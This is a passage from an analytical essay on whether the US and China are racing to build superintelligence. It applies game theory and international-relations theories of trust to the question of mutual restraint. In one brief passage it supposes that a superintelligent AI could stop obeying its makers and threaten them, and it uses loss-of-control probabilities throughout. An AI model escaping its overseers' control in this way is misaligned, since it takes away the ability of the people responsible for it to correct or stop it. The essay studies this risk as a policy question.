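Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke therefore still seem to be right that the Chinese state has no crash programme for superintelligence, but it is now harder to say that nobody in China is trying to build it. The blogger jacquesthibs suggests in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. If China's leaders came to believe this warning,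 they might become more cautious or decide that they couldn't risk coming second.

At the end of 2026, Beijing is probably best described as determined not to be left behind. That aim is defensive, but a country's efforts to catch up look much like an attempt to win until it has caught up.

American behaviour is also less consistent than the slogans suggest. The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture either. A government that was sure it could gain a decisive lead would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it catch up. American companies are racing to AGI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think they are mainly racing each other.

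### Superintelligence, products and weapons

Much of the confusion comes from using "the AI race" for several different contests. In one, companies compete for customers for their models and chips. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, argues in the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) that the leading companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, and that people wrongly project this fight onto countries. The United States doesn't become less safe when Alibaba wins a customer from OpenAI. A whole economy that depends on foreign AI does have a security problem, though, because the supplier could cut it off, as has already happened to China with chips.

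Military competition is easier to recognise as a security dilemma, and it doesn't require superintelligence. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. RAND lists military capability alongside economic growth among the things Chinese leaders want from AI. An exhibition hall at a technology park near Beijing, which Xi Jinping visited in February 2026, displays chips designed for nuclear missiles alongside brain implants that could help paralysed patients speak. Two critics of the race metaphor point out in Lawfare that such a military build-up has no finish line, so neither country can win and then relax.

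A race to superintelligence is the only one that might have a finish line, and it is also the one for which evidence of Chinese government intent is weakest. China's goal of "world leadership" is mostly about factories and hospitals, but American officials may assume it means that China wants superintelligence first. Chinese officials can make the same mistake when Sacks talks about winning and means selling American chips.

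### How talk of a race can start one

Suppose Chinese leaders really think of AI as something like electricity. They hear American officials say that whoever wins in AI will dominate the world. They conclude that the technology may be more powerful than they thought and that the United States means to use it against them. Chinese advisers who favour caution lose arguments, and funding shifts towards AGI. American intelligence notices, and the people who warned of a race now have evidence of one. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race narrative a dangerous fiction partly because it could come true in this way.

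There is good evidence that the narrative has influenced American politics. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Concern about an AGI race also helped shape the Biden administration's policy of slowing China through chip controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and officials have turned the race into an argument against regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but it never became law.

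It is less clear how much of this the narrative caused. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping chips from China, and Trump's have used it to justify selling China some of them. Since it can support both policies, it may do more to justify what people already wanted than to change their minds. Many of the people who promote the narrative stand to gain from it, and Rendall and colleagues compare them to groups in earlier rivalries that had inside information and a private interest in exaggerating foreign threats. That is a reason to check their claims, but not to dismiss them. The narrative also has some basis in what China has said, since American alarm began with China's own 2017 plan.

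Evidence that American talk has changed Chinese policy is weaker. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when Washington released its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In September 2026, just after Amodei had called for continued chip controls to hold China back, China's foreign ministry distrusted American motives enough to dismiss US calls to slow AI down as "fearmongering" and a Cold War tactic.

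American actions have probably mattered more than American words. Researchers at Fudan University describe the chip controls as aimed at the entire process by which China develops frontier AI, and Xi has focused on making the country self-sufficient. He might have wanted that anyway, but the controls gave him an argument for it.

### When motives are mixed

Neither country fits neatly into one of Glaser's categories. Each has real fears about the other, and each has some aims it would keep even without those fears. Reassurance can reduce only fear, so its effect on the competition depends on how much of the competition comes from fear. If Washington convinced Beijing that it had no plans to disable China's nuclear forces, Beijing might feel less need for a crash programme, but it would still want Taiwan, and American companies would still want to sell chips.

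Because motives are mixed, states also need arrangements that are effective against a greedy rival but do not provoke a frightened one. A limit on AI attacks against nuclear command systems might qualify, since a state that wants only safety gives up little by accepting it. Cutting off all trade in computing power would not qualify, because it would provoke a frightened rival.

Disagreements inside each country make its motives harder to read. An analyst in Beijing can cite Krishnan, who thinks AGI is a distraction, or Amodei, who wants democracies to lead and China to change. An analyst in Washington can cite the AI+ Initiative or Tang Jie's memo. Security agencies tend to plan around the most threatening interpretation. A government could try to correct this by making clear who speaks for it, but it would also have to show that it could make its companies keep its promises. If the White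 House promised Beijing not to race to superintelligence, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept racing each other, even a sincere promise would do little to reassure Chinese officials.

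## How much trust mutual restraint would need

If Washington and Beijing both promised not to race to superintelligence, each would risk that the other didn't mean to keep its word. How confident each government would need to be in the other depends on what each stands to gain and lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to calculate the confidence needed.

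### Two games

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. For each state, R is the payoff if both hold back, T if it races while its rival holds back, P if both race, and S if it holds back while its rival races.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, T is larger than R and P is larger than S, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get P, although both prefer R. In a *trust dilemma*, R is larger than T, so a state wants to hold back if its rival does, and races only if it expects its rival to race.

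The two tables below differ only in the value of T. The first payoff in each cell belongs to the state choosing the row.

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Race** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would race, because 12 is more than 10. In the trust dilemma, it needs only a little trust. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. For any trust dilemma, the condition is:

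q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A state loses P − S by holding back against a rival that races, and R − T by racing against a rival that holds back. The formula fits Jervis's conclusion that states cooperate more readily when they lose little by being exploited, gain little by exploiting others, and do much better under mutual cooperation than under mutual competition.

### The argument that superintelligence is a trust dilemma

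The numbers in the trust dilemma table come from Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), with one correction. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, their table gives 2 to a state that holds back against a racer and 0 to a state that races against a restrained rival. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and neither state would need to trust the other. They probably swapped the two numbers by accident, since they write that a state should race if its rival does.

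Their argument runs as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power.
2. Governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
3. Given those two assumptions, a race is extremely dangerous for everyone in it.
4. Each state would therefore rather that nobody built superintelligence than take part in a race.
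5. So a state that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too.

Katzke and Futerman take the first two premises from people who want the United States to race, such as Aschenbrenner, and try to show that these premises lead to the opposite conclusion. They do not defend the premises.

They spend most of the paper defending the third premise. One danger is a preventive attack. A rival would forgo one only if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, if the United States hid its progress, or if the rival thought it could win the race itself. In the first case, the United States would have no reason to hurry. The second would be very hard to achieve, because the project needs enormous data centres. In the third, the rival must be close behind, so the United States has no lead it could give up to work on safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem either, since a rival that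 can steal the research keeps pace and one that can't has more reason to attack.

Another danger is that the builders lose control of the system. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if it stopped obeying them. Katzke and Futerman also think that an AI lead would be decisive only if progress was extremely fast, which would leave very little time to work out how to control the system. Even a system that obeyed its makers would give a few people enough power to overrun their own country's institutions, so a democracy that raced to protect democracy could end up losing it.

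These dangers show that P, the payoff from mutual racing, is low, but that alone doesn't make the race a trust dilemma. A trust dilemma also requires R, the payoff from mutual restraint, to be larger than T, the payoff from building alone. A state whose rival was holding back could test its system for years, and so would face a smaller risk of losing control. Some danger would remain, since the restrained rival might still attack and the builders would still gain frightening power at home. But a leader who expected to hold that power might not consider it a danger.

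### Why 11% can turn into 90%

A wider gap between the payoffs of mutual restraint and mutual racing does not always reduce the trust a state needs, contrary to Katzke and Futerman's claim, because that trust also depends on S, the payoff from restraint when the rival races. In their table, the gap is 9, S is 0, and the trust needed is 11%. If S were −71 instead, because the government thought falling under its rival's control would be far worse than racing, the gap would still be 9, but the trust needed would be 90%.

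Another of the paper's examples gives the same figure. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds, because the chance of disaster is 10% if it builds and 20% if it doesn't. It would hold back if the chance of China building fell below 10%, so it would need to be more than 90% confident of China's restraint.

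So the same paper implies that a state needs very little trust or a great deal, depending on how much worse being dominated would be than joining the race. The view that domination is as bad as extinction is a value judgment that not everyone shares. When asked whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind.

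The example also assumes that building first removes all danger from China. If China might still attack the data centres or finish its own superintelligence, the United States would face that risk on top of the 10%. If the remaining risk of disaster from China were above about 11%, building would be more dangerous than holding back. Given what Katzke and Futerman write about preventive attack, they have good reason to think this risk might be that high.

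Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no country is guaranteed to race and that each is much less likely to do so if the other holds back. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. Their claim about restraint is plausible if China is also in a trust dilemma, but if China is in a prisoner's dilemma, American restraint would mostly help China win.

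### A state that trusts its own AI

Which game a state is in depends heavily on how likely it thinks it is to lose control of a superintelligence it builds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple way to calculate this. Let W be the value of winning with a controllable superintelligence, D the harm from losing control, and p the chance of losing control. If neither state builds, both get zero. A state that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pD, so it prefers restraint only if this is negative.

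The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when p passes 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks restraint makes no sense unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. In a passage the post quotes, Ash argues that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI is the same act as using it, so a state that holds back has nothing to retaliate with.

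The post's answer is that the fear of losing never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, because losing doesn't affect the comparison between R and T. But it does affect S, and therefore how much trust a state needs. The table applies the threshold formula to the post's payoffs, assuming that loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good and that both states are equally likely to win a race.

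| Chance of losing control | Trust needed if losing the race is as bad as winning is good | Trust needed if losing the race is as bad as losing control |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 10% | Certainty | Certainty |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

A government that puts the risk from the technology at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. A rival that puts the risk at 30% would gladly join a pact, but would be wrong to trust the first government to keep it. An agreement to hold back can sustain itself only if both governments fear the technology enough.

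Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or higher. These estimates are close to the point where the game changes, and where a small shift in opinion greatly changes how much trust a state needs. A president or general secretary may also think differently from these researchers and executives. A commenter on the post adds that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would save him from dying of old age, which would make winning worth more to him than to his country.

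### Who pays for an accident

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first well-known mathematical model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety. Disaster becomes more likely as the teams grow more hostile to one another, as more teams join, and, less obviously, as they learn more about each other's progress. (That last result clashes with Kreps's hope that openness would make a race safer.)

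Later models differ mainly in how they treat accidents. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster and pay less, but bear the risk of an accident themselves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security only as its own AI capability minus a share of its rival's, and concludes from this that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. The measure leaves out catastrophe, so a state in the model has nothing to weigh against speed.

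*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) adds a shared catastrophe to the model. Two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to come first, which has an expected benefit g. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when g is larger than c, and in a trust dilemma when c is larger. In the trust dilemma, the threshold formula simplifies to g/c.

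Suppose coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. Then g is 20. If the shared cost is 40, each country must be more than 50% confident that the other will keep to the normal pace. If the shared cost is 100, each need only be more than 20% confident.

In a version with many rounds, countries can also punish cheating by accelerating in return. This works best when a steady pace brings good returns and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. As AGI gets closer, the threat of future punishment weakens, so a pact would be weakest when the countries needed it most. Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation (*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*).

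Tan (2025) reaches a much gloomier result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, the race has already begun, and a catastrophe would ruin both states whichever one caused it. The danger is therefore the same whether a state waits or hurries, so only the prize affects its decision. States deploy AI systems that they expect to leave them worse off, and making the catastrophe more severe causes this to happen in more cases. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

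The two results are compatible. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country whose rival has already accelerated incurs c whatever it does, so it gains g by accelerating too. Fear of catastrophe can keep a race from starting but does little to stop one already under way, so trust is much more useful before a race starts than after.

However, the cancellation holds only if a second racer adds no danger. If two hurried projects are more likely to cause a disaster than one, a state makes itself safer by holding back even when its rival doesn't. Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage they cause and sharing the winnings, which would make coming second less frightening.

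### The state that is behind

Most of these models treat the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. Each state can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and the technology is fairly predictable. According to the paper's formulas, both states race if the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

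Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win four times out of five when both make the same choice. The leader is willing to match a pause even if losing control would do it almost no harm, because it will probably win anyway. The state behind will match a pause only if losing control would be more than 3.1 times as bad as winning would be good. Its promise to pause is therefore harder to believe, even though it is the weaker party. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports in its title that people playing a race game behave similarly.

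In each round of that experiment, two players who both develop unsafely earn more than two who both develop safely, so a single round poses no dilemma. Over the whole race, though, two safe players can expect 59 points, while two unsafe players can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding an accident. Once the risk of an accident passes about 13%, both would do better to develop safely, but each is still tempted to develop unsafely in every round.

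Roussel and colleagues may be too pessimistic about the state that is behind. Their moratorium is a pause that, in their model, ends with one state building superintelligence safely and, in the example above, taking everything, so the state behind is being asked to accept a slower loss. A pact under which nobody built superintelligence would offer that state much more, because it would avoid domination altogether. If the United States wanted China to accept a pause, it would have to explain what happens when the pause ends.

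### Proving that one can be trusted

A government rarely knows which game its rival is playing. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) asked how a state could find out. In his approach, a trustworthy state has the preferences of a trust dilemma and would rather cooperate than exploit its rival's cooperation, while an untrustworthy state has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is the probability that the other side is trustworthy, and it does not change the payoffs.

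States can learn about each other by starting with smaller stakes. The stakes must be large enough that an untrustworthy state would rather cheat at once than cooperate now and cheat later, but small enough that a trustworthy state will risk cooperating. Cooperating at that level is a *costly signal*, meaning an act that only a trustworthy state would find worthwhile. In the full model, such a level exists however suspicious the two sides are, although more suspicious states have to start lower.

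Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random and privately gave each one payoffs that made them "benign" or "hostile". Everyone knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two thirds. Each pair played a first round for varying stakes and then a second for up to a dollar each.

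Kydd's mechanism worked only partly. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate, as the model predicts. But when the chance of a benign partner was only a third, these pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even after moderate stakes. People who started out suspicious stayed suspicious more often than they should have. Presidents may behave differently from students playing for a dollar, but it is hard to see why they would be less suspicious with a country at stake.

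*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* points out that when a state punishes every bad move and rewards every good one, it becomes harder to judge the other side's motives. Even a hostile state then has a strong incentive to behave well, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of its motives. A government may have to choose between getting cooperation now and learning whether the other state is hostile.

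AI also makes signalling harder. A government that is sure it can control its AI would rather build than hold back, so it counts as untrustworthy in Kydd's sense even if it is peaceful. To reassure its rival, a government therefore has to show that it fears the technology as well as that it means no harm. Cancelling its most advanced training run would be better evidence of that fear than a speech about AI risk.

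The other difficulty is that small steps help only if no single step is decisive. Two states could begin by sharing safety research, then limit the size of their largest training runs, learning about each other each time. But if the last step towards superintelligence brings a decisive lead, a state that intended to cheat would keep its promises until then. Inspections could help at that point, and Katzke and Futerman note that they need not be perfect, because a state in a trust dilemma never needs to be certain. But inspections would still have to detect the breach before the cheating state had finished building.

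## The argument that trust changes interests and identities

In Kydd's model, states can find out what their rivals want, but their own preferences don't change. A government that discovers its rival has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma can only protect itself. The political scientist Ali Bilgic argues in *Trust in world politics* (2014) that actors redefine their interests and identities as they learn to trust each other. He calls this trust-learning. If it works between states, they may lose the preferences that put them in a prisoner's dilemma.

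### What the usual accounts leave out

Bilgic criticizes both the account of trust as a calculation, which he calls "rationalist", and the moral account, which he calls "normative". He criticizes the first most clearly in a Turkish article, *“Güvenlik İkilemi”ni Yeniden Düşünmek* ("Rethinking the 'Security Dilemma'", 2011). He objects there that Kydd reduces trust to something that helps self-interested actors cooperate, and ignores what a trusting relationship does to their identities.

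One of his examples is the "live and let live" truces in some trenches of the First World War. Soldiers on both sides had an interest in staying alive, but Marek Kohn, whose book on trust Bilgic cites, thought this interest could not explain the truces by itself. Friendly gestures, a shared idea of how to behave and some sympathy for the men opposite also mattered.

The normative account allows for these feelings, but it is better at explaining why people trust each other than how trusting changes them. Some scholars think this kind of trust grows only among people who share a culture, which would make it unlikely between two hostile ethnic groups, or between Washington and Beijing. Bilgic agrees with Uslaner that people can extend moral trust to strangers.

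In *Security through trust‐building in the Euro‐Mediterranean cooperation* (2010), Bilgic adds that trust between governments can prolong a bad situation. The European Union and North African governments trusted each other enough to cooperate on keeping the Mediterranean stable. This cooperation suited the governments, but it left authoritarian rulers largely unchallenged and gave civil society groups little say.

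### How trust-learning proceeds

Bilgic points out that nobody can demand trust, so one side must offer it first, while still afraid of what it doesn't know about the other. Booth and Wheeler once thought a leader could begin with a dramatic gesture, a "leap in the dark". According to a review in E-International Relations, Wheeler's later work puts more weight on leaders meeting face to face.

The first result is what Bilgic, following Booth and Wheeler, calls *minimalist trust*, in which the two sides assure each other that they will not harm each other's interests. In *maximalist trust*, each side also expects the other to look after its interests and values, even in circumstances neither foresaw.

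Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of their training runs, and Chinese researchers then discover how to build a much more powerful model without exceeding the limit. With only minimalist trust, American officials might expect China to keep the discovery secret and use it, since the agreement doesn't forbid this. With maximalist trust, they would expect China to call them and propose changing the agreement. AI research produces many surprises, so an agreement about it would depend heavily on what each side did in situations the text didn't cover.

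As trust deepens, each side starts to treat the other's insecurity as its own problem. Bilgic illustrates this way of thinking with a 1992 statement in which the European Commission said that instability and unemployment in Mediterranean countries "are also our problems". But the Commission said it was worried partly about migration to Europe. Its goals may have stayed the same, and it may only have realised that unemployment in Morocco affected whether it would achieve them. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a government has come to care about its neighbours or has become better at working out what serves its own interests.

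The last change is in whom people count as "we". In his doctoral thesis, *Transcending Europe’s Immigration Security Dilemma* (2010), Bilgic expects people to add a wider, common identity to those they already have. Americans and Chinese would not have to stop being American or Chinese. He also insists that the change reach ordinary people, because rules agreed between leaders remain fragile if their publics still fear and hate each other.

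### The immigration case

Bilgic applies the theory to relations between Europeans and migrants from sub-Saharan Africa who enter Europe illegally in search of protection. Many Europeans feel insecure when unknown numbers of people cross their borders unregistered. The European Union responded by patrolling the Mediterranean and moving migration controls into North Africa. This made legal ways of seeking protection scarcer and more expensive, so migrants took more dangerous routes and the illegal immigration that worried Europeans increased.

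Bilgic's *Rethinking Security in the Age of Migration* contrasts a fatalist response to migration, "Keep them out!", with a transcender response, which is to learn trust. Examples of the second in his thesis include City of Sanctuary, a British movement that tries to spread a culture of hospitality, and programmes that offer migrants mentoring and friendship. Europeans who take part stop seeing migrants only as a source of danger, and the two groups can begin to develop what Bilgic calls a "we-feeling".

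Bilgic's case shows how trust-learning might look in practice, but it is weak evidence that trust-learning works. He describes it as an illustration of a theoretical perspective. He interviewed no migrants, and he acknowledges that he picked people who had already chosen to overcome their fears. People who volunteer to befriend refugees were probably more trusting than their neighbours to begin with. To show that the programmes changed people, one would have to compare volunteers before and after they took part, or compare them with similar people who didn't.

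The case also differs from an arms race because trust is easier. The migrants are not building weapons in response to European patrols. If a mentor misjudges one person, the harm is usually limited, whereas a government that misjudges a nuclear-armed rival puts its whole population at risk.

### How far trust could take two states

The best evidence that states can make this kind of change comes from security communities. Combined with Bilgic's account of trust-learning, Booth and Wheeler's argument about such communities runs roughly as follows:

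1. No government can ever be certain what another government intends, now or later.
2. How a government responds to this uncertainty depends on what it wants and whom it counts as "we", as well as on how likely it thinks an attack is.
3. Interests and identities develop partly through dealings with others, so they can change.
4. When two sides repeatedly take the risk of trusting each other and neither abuses it, each comes to value the other's security, and they begin to share an identity.
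5. If this change spreads from leaders to institutions and the public, the two sides stop preparing for war with each other.
6. They have then left the security dilemma behind for practical purposes, even though the uncertainty remains.

Fatalists accept the first premise and base their own case on it. Relations between the United States and Britain illustrate the second. British submarines carry enough nuclear weapons to devastate the United States, and American planners cannot be certain who will govern Britain in thirty years, but they do not arm against it.

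Booth and Wheeler's conclusion is more modest than the word "transcend" suggests. They compare uncertainty to a house in which a security community is only one of the safer rooms, meaning that its members are safer but still live with uncertainty.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Western Europe shows that former enemies can form a security community, but not that trust led them to do so. A shared identity may also harm outsiders. Bilgic, Hoogensen Gjorv and Wilcock (2019), in *Trust, distrust and security*, warn that a community's trust in itself can go along with distrust of "the other". A group of democracies that grew closer by building AI together might therefore come to trust China less.

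### What changes in the game

It matters whether trust changes beliefs or interests, as a small change to the games in the previous section shows. Suppose each state gets 10 from mutual restraint, 12 from racing alone, 5 from mutual racing, and 0 from holding back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so better information about the rival will never produce restraint.

Suppose that each state also cares somewhat about how the other does. With a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.3 times the other's payoff to its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 10 + 3 = 13, while racing alone is still worth 12 because the exploited rival gets nothing. Mutual racing is worth 6.5, and holding back alone is worth 3.6, which is 0.3 times the rival's 12. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, so the states are in a trust dilemma. The table shows how the trust they need varies with the weight.

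| Weight on the other's payoff | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 13 | 12 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 12 | 7.5 | 6 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 17.5 | 12 | 8.75 | 9 | None |

The game changes once each state gives the welfare of the rival's people more than 0.2 times the weight it gives its own people's, so the states don't have to care deeply about each other. A weight of a third would be enough. But at low weights, each state still needs a lot of ordinary trust that the other will hold back. Above a weight of about 0.71, a state would hold back even if it knew its rival was racing, which few citizens would want from their government.

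The weights are invented, and nobody knows how to measure them for real governments. If one state gives the other a weight of 0.5 and gets a weight of 0 in return, the other will race whatever the first does. Each state must still judge how much the other cares about its interests, so trust-learning adds to Kydd's account without replacing it.

### Intentions can change back

The most serious challenge to the transcender argument is *offensive realism*, the theory behind Mearsheimer's fatalism. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), which Booth and Wheeler quote, Mearsheimer argues that the international system forces states to act aggressively even if they want only safety, because a state is safest when it is the only great power.

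Trust does little to answer this argument, which is mainly about the future. The realists Mearsheimer and Dale Copeland doubt that a state can safely rely on a neighbour's good intentions indefinitely, even if they are real today. A coup or an election could return the weight in the table to zero overnight while leaving the neighbour with all its weapons.

Booth and Wheeler can reply that uncertainty about the future is the same everywhere, so it cannot by itself explain why some neighbours prepare for war and others, such as France and Germany, don't. This uncertainty is also why Bilgic wants trust to reach the public. A new leader would find it hard to turn citizens against a neighbouring country where millions of them have friends and business partners, and the attempt would give the neighbour some warning.

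Offensive realists argue that France and Germany did not have to fear each other because the United States protected them. Mearsheimer warned in 1990 that Europe could become unstable after the Cold War. Western Europe did not return to military rivalry, but some American troops stayed, so the outcome is consistent with both the realist explanation and the argument that trust changed states' interests and identities.

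AI strengthens the realist objection in one respect, because a compounding lead could leave other states only months to respond to a newly hostile government. The danger is greater if a state has agreed to let a trusted partner build superintelligence first, since that means also trusting every later government that inherits the technology. If both states have agreed not to build it, a hostile successor would at least have more development left to do.

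### Whether trust or interest comes first

A sceptic may accept that rivals' interests sometimes change but doubt that trust is the cause. Something else, such as a shared enemy or an economic crisis, may change their interests first, so that they cooperate out of self-interest and only later come to trust each other. In the example, if the value of racing alone fell from 12 to 9, the states would be in a trust dilemma even if neither cared about the other.

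Bilgic can accept much of this. In the Turkish article he says that trust always has an element of interest, and minimalist trust may require little more than that. Balzacq similarly thinks trust can emerge from a relationship whether or not the parties considered each other trustworthy at the start. On this view, two states could begin cooperating for selfish reasons and come to value each other's security as they cooperate.

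Cases in which the original reason for cooperating disappears could help distinguish the two explanations. If the states keep cooperating to their own disadvantage, trust probably changed their interests or identities, whereas a return to competition would mean it had changed little. Such cases are rare and usually have several possible explanations. In 2015, after Bilgic's article had appeared, Ruzicka and Keating listed the process of building trust among the subjects that still needed theoretical work.

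The sceptic's explanation might offer more hope for restraint in AI. As the previous section showed, a government that thinks it would probably lose control of a superintelligence has a selfish reason to want restraint. A frightening accident or a convincing experiment could give both governments that reason, even if neither came to like the other. Each would still need to believe that the other was frightened too, but that is much less demanding than forming a shared identity.

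### States that need their rivals

Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, doubts the assumption, shared by the theories discussed so far, that states trapped in a security dilemma want to get out. She argues that besides physical safety, states want *ontological security*, a stable sense of who they are. People get this sense from routines, especially in their dealings with others who matter to them, and even a harmful routine can provide it. An abused wife may stay with her husband partly because she knows how to be his wife and cannot imagine who she would be without him.

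Mitzen thinks states can become attached to conflict in the same way. In a long rivalry, officials know what to worry about, whom to watch and what their country stands for, and they would lose that certainty in peace. Her theory would help explain why John Foster Dulles, Kennedy, Nixon and Reagan all reacted to Soviet moves with similar distrust despite their very different personalities. She thinks the cause is the relationship between the two states, which outlasted each of these men.

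In the example, the rivalry adds something to the payoff from mutual racing. If it adds more than 5, both states prefer racing to mutual restraint. Reassurance would then fail for a reason Kydd's model doesn't include, because each state might understand its rival perfectly well and still not want to stop. An American government that saw itself as leading the free world's race against China, or a Chinese one that saw itself as breaking an American blockade, might lose part of its identity by calling off the race.

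One could reasonably question whether a state can have a sense of self. Mitzen replies that the idea is no odder than one scholars already accept, that states have bodies to protect. East Germany, for example, "died" without losing a single citizen. She also argues, less metaphorically, that citizens draw part of their own identity from their country's difference from others, so leaders have reason to preserve that difference.

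Mitzen's theory still leaves some room for states to learn to trust each other. Like Bilgic, she thinks states form their identities through their relationships, so a different relationship could sustain a different identity. She also distinguishes states that follow their routines rigidly from those that can examine them. A rigid state treats a generous offer from its rival as a disturbance and clings harder to its old habits, whereas a more reflective one can learn from the offer. Mitzen suggests that truth commissions and joint panels on Cold War history help groups to become more reflective. Once former rivals are used to cooperating, the same attachment to routine should help to keep them cooperating.

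Mitzen presents this as a concept for others to test, and uses the Cold War and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict only as illustrations. The parties to both conflicts had other reasons to distrust each other. But if she is right, the rivalry over AI will be easier to change now than after a generation of officials has built careers on it.

### When trust is misplaced

Trust-learning makes states willing to cooperate on weaker evidence, which is both its purpose and its main danger. A state that gives its rival a weight of 0.5 will hold back if it sees at least a 33% chance that the rival will too. If it puts that chance at 40%, it holds back, and the expected payoff for its own people is 4, compared with 7.8 if it had raced. If the 0 in the table stands for conquest, the government has accepted a 60% chance of conquest out of concern for a country that may not feel the same concern in return.

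No government should do this, and the advocates of trust do not ask it to. In their account, minimalist trust comes first and concern for the other side is mutual. Both conditions lower the risk, but a hostile government could still keep its promises until the last step and then cheat, and it would gain more by cheating the friendlier its rival had become.

Booth and Wheeler reply that distrust can also be fatal. They accept that offensive realism may offer some short-term security, especially to the strongest states, but think it perpetuates a system of war with ever more dangerous weapons. This is a good argument when the danger of racing is high for everyone, but it doesn't show that a particular government should trust a particular rival. The more a state stands to lose from one betrayal, the more it should want protection that doesn't depend on the other side's goodwill, and a betrayal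 that gave a rival a decisive lead in AI would be close to the worst case.

### Whether there is time

The Western European security community began to form in the late 1940s and took decades to mature. The hospitality that Bilgic describes also develops slowly, since it depends on people spending time together. AI companies release new models every few months. If superintelligence is a few years away or less, Americans and Chinese are very unlikely to develop a shared identity before it arrives.

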